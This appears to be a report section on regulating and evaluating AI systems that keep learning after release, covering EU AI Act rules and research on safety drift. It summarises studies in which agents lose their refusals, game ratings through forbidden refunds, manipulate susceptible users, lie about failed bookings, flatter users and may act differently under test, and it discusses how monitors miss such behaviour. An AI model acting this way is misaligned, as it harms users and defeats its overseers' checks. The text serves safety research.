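A device can have a plan without learning continuously. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices on the market as "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change over time. The plans so far are therefore weak evidence of how the FDA would treat a device that updates every night. Its manufacturer might struggle to list specific changes in advance, because they would depend on data that hasn't arrived yet.

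The EU's AI Act deals directly with learning systems only if they are *high-risk*, a category that covers certain safety-critical products and listed uses in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show in a *conformity assessment* that the system meets the Act's requirements. A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

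Continuous learning would be impossible in practice if every update counted as a substantial modification. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a change to a system that keeps learning after release, or to its performance, does not count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the assessment must have covered the change.

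Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, reads this as a limited exemption, because changes beyond what the provider assessed could create new risks. In one of his examples, an employer uses software to rank job applicants and regularly retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications, and its performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. Whether that is a substantial modification depends largely on what the first assessment allowed for, which gives providers a reason to define the assessment's scope broadly. A useful limit would be a number, such as a maximum difference in error rates between groups, with each update compared to the version that passed the assessment so that small shifts can't add up unnoticed.

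A separate rule, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, covers feedback loops. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain. Suppose the recruiting software ranks women too low and then learns from records of who got the job. Fewer women are hired, and the new records seem to confirm the ranking. The article doesn't prescribe a test for this, but the developer could arrange interviews for a small random sample of applicants, regardless of rank, and compare their results with the software's predictions.

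Testing for such bias requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, providers may process sensitive personal data for this purpose if other data would not be enough and they meet strict conditions. The amendment left the exception for learning systems and the rule on feedback loops unchanged. It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

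Systems on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. It is unclear when a system that updates itself every night has changed that much. The amendment also requires the European Commission to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

The Act's treatment of live testing is also uncertain. The Act exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a separate legal route for such tests. Schnurr finds no equivalent for general-purpose models or for systems that are not high-risk, and asks how the Act treats an A/B test that sends some users to an updated model. In June 2026 the Commission was still writing guidelines on substantial modification.

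Neither the FDA's plans nor these EU rules would necessarily have stopped the GPT-4o update. ChatGPT was a general assistant, and Schnurr notes that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare an update with.

Approving each system separately can also miss problems that arise between systems. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one program estimates surgical risk and another uses that estimate to decide when to alert nurses after surgery. The maker of the first program retrains it on more recent patients, within the limits of its plan, and its estimates improve. But the second program's alert thresholds were set for the old estimates, so its warnings may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. To catch this, the hospital would have to test both programs together before accepting the update.

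## Testing how behaviour may change with experience

A release check approves one version of a system, but users may soon have many different ones. Suppose the router company's assistant keeps separate notes for each of 2,000 business clients. Six months after the release check, it may follow the refund rules with one client and break them with another. If each client has one session a day, running 500 test questions on each client's version after every session would mean grading a million answers a day.

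Several studies have found that experience changes how AI systems behave, so the company can't ignore the problem by assuming that notes change only what the assistant knows.

### Agents that became less safe

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent repair ordinary software for three rounds and save strategies from its attempts, while its weights stayed fixed. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the saved strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

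Such a decline can be gradual or sudden. A model that trained its own weights on exercises it had written became steadily less safe over 200 training steps. In a customer-service simulation, an agent with a memory behaved consistently until round 60 of 100, then abruptly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. Shao and colleagues tested this agent on only ten queries at a time, so the measurements are rough, but the agent's logs support their explanation.

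In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents only harmless tasks to learn from. They compared seven models on three safety tests before and after learning, and the share of harmful requests carried out rose in all 21 comparisons. To check whether longer prompts alone could explain the change, they replaced the retrieved lessons with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful web-browsing requests that five of the agents carried out.

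| Model | Before learning | With retrieved lessons | With extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the lessons therefore mattered much more than their length. Lessons from completed tasks describe how to get things done, and Zhao and colleagues think this makes an agent more inclined to act when it should refuse. But in a household simulation, 39% of the cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from safe to unsafe occurred because the lessons had corrected the format of its output, which allowed it to carry out harmful tasks it had previously failed at. Evaluators should therefore record whether an agent refused a harmful task or tried and failed.

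An agent can also become less safe simply because it meets harder cases later. To rule this out, *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each learning agent with a copy that never learned. The agents were personal assistants with access to a fictional person's email, calendar and finances. After each learning agent had done five ordinary tasks, the researchers switched off its learning and gave both agents the same five safety tests. One agent had written itself a tool that removed private details only if asked to.

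The learning agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and their partners failed none, but the zero results from the selection, because the researchers had searched for tests that only the learning agent would fail. Across all 3,435 attempts in the search, including the discarded tests, the learning agents failed 32% and their partners 24%. These figures also come from a search for failures, so they show that learning can cause harm but not how often it would in ordinary use. None of these three studies used the histories of real users.

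### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users to study what they would learn. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs, and some of these users approved when it encouraged them to act on those urges. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to this encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from context. It encouraged them to do harmful things and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

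Standard tests of flattery and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original. If 2% of the router company's customers were susceptible, a random sample of 500 questions would include only about ten from those customers.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour partly backfired. In another setting, a chatbot learned to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. Adding safety examples to the therapy chatbot's training did little to reduce the harm, though the chatbot scored better on standard tests.

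In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) later found similar trade-offs when they trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

There is less evidence from real users. The GPT-4o update showed that ratings can contribute to flattery in a live product, but the finding about susceptible minorities comes from simulation. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of Meta's chat characters, the later ones trained partly on live conversations. The main reward came from trained annotators because user signals were noisy. To select training examples, the developers used predictions of which answers would get a thumbs-up or keep a user talking. In week-long A/B tests, seven of eight new models increased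 engagement, but this does not rule out manipulation of a small group of users.

### Memory and flattery

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses the most realistic conversation histories. For two weeks, 38 people asked a study chatbot their ordinary questions, about 90 each. The researchers then asked several models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without this history, and checked whether the answers ever indicated that the user was in the wrong.

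Giving models a memory profile summarising the user increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change, so memory does not always have this effect. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even with an artificial history unrelated to the user. Extra context alone therefore affected that model, unlike Zhao and colleagues' agents.

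These histories were real, but GPT-4.1 Mini had written the chatbot's side of all of them. The other models had not influenced the conversations they were given, so the experiment leaves out the feedback loop in which a flattering assistant changes what its user says next.

Users change as well. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people asked language models for advice daily for five days. Several changes came mainly from repeated use and also occurred with a model that had no memory of the user. A company that wants to measure the effect of memory therefore needs a control group that has the same number of sessions with a model that lacks memory.

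### Simulating the future

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators should study how a learning system might change before it is released. One aim is to map the capabilities and tendencies it could develop, and how likely each is under normal use or deliberate manipulation. The other is to forecast how a particular user's copy will change, early enough to intervene. For the router company, mapping might show that 3% of clients' assistants end up ignoring the refund rules, and forecasting would identify which clients are at risk.

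The procedure has five steps:

1. Create many copies of the system and give each a simulated user, a fixed script or the freedom to choose its own tasks.
2. Run a long series of sessions with feedback, and let each copy learn as it would in real use.
3. At intervals, save a snapshot of each copy and switch off learning in the snapshot.
4. Test the snapshot's capabilities and tendencies, then let the original copy continue.
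5. Train a forecaster to predict later test results from an earlier state and the inputs that followed.

The tests should include actions as well as opinions, because an assistant may still state the refund rule correctly while issuing forbidden refunds through its payment tool. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) compares a model's opinions and actions before and after it reads more material. The best evidence about manipulation comes from experiments with real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in the US, the UK and India that measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and decisions changed. Such experiments are too expensive to repeat on hundreds of snapshots, but a company could run one on a few snapshots from the end of the simulation.

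### What 50 histories can detect

Suppose the router company simulates 50 clients for 200 sessions each and tests every copy after sessions 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200. It tests more often at the start because Zhao and colleagues found that safety fell fastest early on. The plan requires 10,000 sessions. The simulated histories in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a test of long-term memory, have about 16 turns per session, and at that length the company would need to simulate about 160,000 turns. If it asks each of the 250 snapshots 500 questions, it would also have to grade 125,000 answers.

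If a session costs 20 cents and each graded answer costs 2 cents, the total is $4,500. At five minutes per session, each history takes about 17 hours, but all 50 can run in parallel. The plan is affordable because only the notes change. Simulating 50 futures of the nightly weight updates, each 200 nights long, would require the company to run the nightly job 10,000 times.

A test of 500 questions measures a 4% rate of forbidden refunds to within about 1.7 percentage points, which is precise enough for one snapshot. The small number of histories is a bigger limitation. If a share *p* of clients' assistants deteriorate, the chance that *n* independent histories include at least one such assistant is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

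| Share of assistants that go bad | Chance that 50 histories include one | Histories needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 92% | 59 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

The plan can therefore reliably detect only outcomes that affect about 6% of clients or more. Testing each history more often does not help, because tests cannot find an outcome in a history that never leads to it. In a service with 100 million users, an outcome too rare for the plan to detect reliably could still affect more than a million people.

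More frequent tests help locate a change. If an assistant passes after session 100 and fails after session 200, the company knows only that its behaviour changed somewhere in between. If the company saved the assistant's notes after every session, it can test the midpoint, then the midpoint of the half containing the change, and so on, finding the session with seven extra tests. This works only for lasting changes. Five tests could miss a temporary drop entirely, like those that De Lange and colleagues found in networks learning new tasks.

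Rare outcomes also make it hard to train the forecaster. If 6% of histories go bad, the forecaster has only three bad examples to learn from. The company could simulate more clients who push for refunds, then give those histories less weight when it estimates how common the problem is. It should also test the forecaster on histories left out of training, and check whether about 20% of those with a predicted risk of 20% go bad.

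No study here has tested such a forecaster on a system that keeps learning. The closest evidence is *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026), which trained a model to predict another model's behaviour from one of its reasoning traces. The trained model predicted, for example, whether the other model would answer consistently if run again, and did so better than strong models that simply read the trace. But the other model was not learning between runs.

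### Why forecasts may fail

Small differences between two copies may grow until nobody can predict where either will end up. Suppose two assistants differ by δ₀ in how often they promise refunds, and the difference grows exponentially at a rate λ per session. If the company can tolerate a forecast error of at most *E*, its forecasts are useful for

ln(*E* / δ₀) / λ sessions.

If the difference doubles every 20 sessions, λ is about 0.035, and an initial difference of 0.1 percentage points grows to an error of 10 points after about 133 sessions. Measuring the starting point ten times as precisely delays this only to about 199 sessions, a limitation that weather forecasts share.

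Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it plausible that small differences in experience could make learning AI systems behave very differently, but they don't show that this happens. The company can test for it by running a simulated client twice, changing one word in the second run, and checking whether the assistant's behaviour diverges much more than it does between two identical runs. One pair that does so is evidence of sensitivity, but pairs that stay close, however many there are, can't rule it out in other cases. Even if the company can't predict which clients' assistants will start behaving badly, it may be able to estimate how many will, just as climate is easier to predict than the weather on a given day.

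Simulations can also miss entire outcomes. Suppose the assistant looks up the ten most similar notes and usually does what most of them describe. Whichever remedy dominates a client's early notes, repairs or refunds, will then become more common. Mostly repairs and mostly refunds are both *attractors*, states that nearby histories move towards. If the simulated clients rarely ask for refunds, all 50 histories may end in mostly repairs, and so may another 5,000 of the same kind. The company should start some histories with notes full of refunds and see whether the assistant recovers.

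*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that agents that were well behaved at first converged towards bad behaviour as they learned, so good initial behaviour does not guarantee that an agent will stay well behaved. It is also hard to tell when a system's behaviour has settled. In Zhao and colleagues' main experiments, safety levelled off after an early decline, but it kept falling in longer runs of about 800 steps.

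The simulated users may be unrealistic too. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), the same simulated user completed 62.8% of workflows when the assistant reported only success or failure, and 92.8% when it repeated the details of each attempt, because the simulated user no longer had to remember them. If the router assistant's replies become longer as it learns, its simulated clients may do better for this reason alone. When the simulated user kept its own record, the standard deviation between reply styles fell from 12.4 points to 2.0.

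Some simulations are unrealistic on purpose. *MemEvoBench* (2026) builds sets of memories in which three out of five are misleading, to see whether an agent becomes more biased as it adds memories of its own. This kind of test can reveal a weakness but can't show how common the problem would be among ordinary users.

Finally, a system may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a system that chooses its own tasks might then avoid exploring what it would explore in real use, so its simulated history would be misleading from the start. The company can compare the assistant's test answers for simulated clients with those for consenting real clients who have had the same number of sessions. If the assistant promises forbidden refunds in 4% of answers for the simulated clients and 9% for the real ones, the simulation leaves out something that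 affects its behaviour. But the assistant might recognise the test questions in both cases, so staff should also check a sample of the answers that real clients received.

### Whether existing tests are enough

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that output filters are useful for blocking clearly harmful outputs but may miss newly learned behaviour or catch it too late. For instance, a forbidden refund offer looks like a normal, polite answer unless the filter checks the client's purchase date. They are responding to people who argue that companies need only filter a system's outputs, since a filter can block a harmful answer no matter how the system learned to give it.

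Das and colleagues tested a more thorough monitor, which read an agent's reasoning before the agent acted. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs from agents that had changed their notes or instructions, but only 55% from agents that had changed their tools. An agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool it uses. Monitoring is worthwhile, but these results don't support relying on it alone.

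Another objection is that developers already do this work when they *red-team* a model, which means trying to make it misbehave, or fine-tune it to see what it could become. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that the aim is similar but that current practice ignores what a deployed system will experience. Evaluators can run the same red-team tests on the snapshots, so they only need to add the histories that come before the tests. Without those histories, Shao and colleagues would have tested their coding agent only before its safety declined.

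Researchers who study online learning have long tested systems after each learning step, and some would apply the same methods here. Pacchiardi and colleagues object that such tests assume well-defined tasks, while a general assistant has countless tasks and may learn separately for each user. This objection is strong for the 2,000 client memories but much weaker for the company's shared nightly update, because that update produces one new version a day, which the company can test directly. Simulated histories are most useful where there are too many copies to test.

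A more pessimistic view is that every general-purpose learning system will be too sensitive, or have too many end states, for this approach to work. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this may be true, but say only experiments on current systems can settle the question.

### Limiting how far a system can change

If forecasts are reliable for only a limited time, developers can design the system to stop learning after that time until it passes a check. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this *gated adaptation*. The router company could let each client's assistant take notes for 50 sessions, then block new notes until a snapshot passes the tests. With one session a day per client, about 40 of the 2,000 assistants would reach the limit each day, so the company would grade 20,000 answers a day instead of a million.

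They also suggest *circuit breakers*, which pause or reverse learning when a monitor detects that a system is becoming unpredictable or moving towards unfamiliar behaviour. A third option is a *contractive* update rule, which brings two different states closer together when they receive the same inputs. For example, if the assistant kept only the client's own messages from the last 20 sessions, two copies that received the same 20 sessions would end up with identical memories, whatever came before. But the assistant would forget everything useful from earlier sessions.

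Simpler fixes have helped only partly. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat memories as references and decide independently, which raised its refusal rate to 66.9%, still far below its original level. When Zhao and colleagues added memories of refusals, their agents carried out fewer harmful requests but also refused more harmless ones. The forum post *angles of attack for continual learning safety* proposes training a model's character so that later learning can't easily override it, even by changing the weights.

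Automatic rollback also erases useful notes. If a client's assistant fails after session 200 and the company restores its notes from session 150, the client has to explain 50 sessions' worth of problems again. The company could instead find the session where the behaviour changed and delete only the notes from that session. It would then have to test the assistant again, because later notes may repeat the same mistake.
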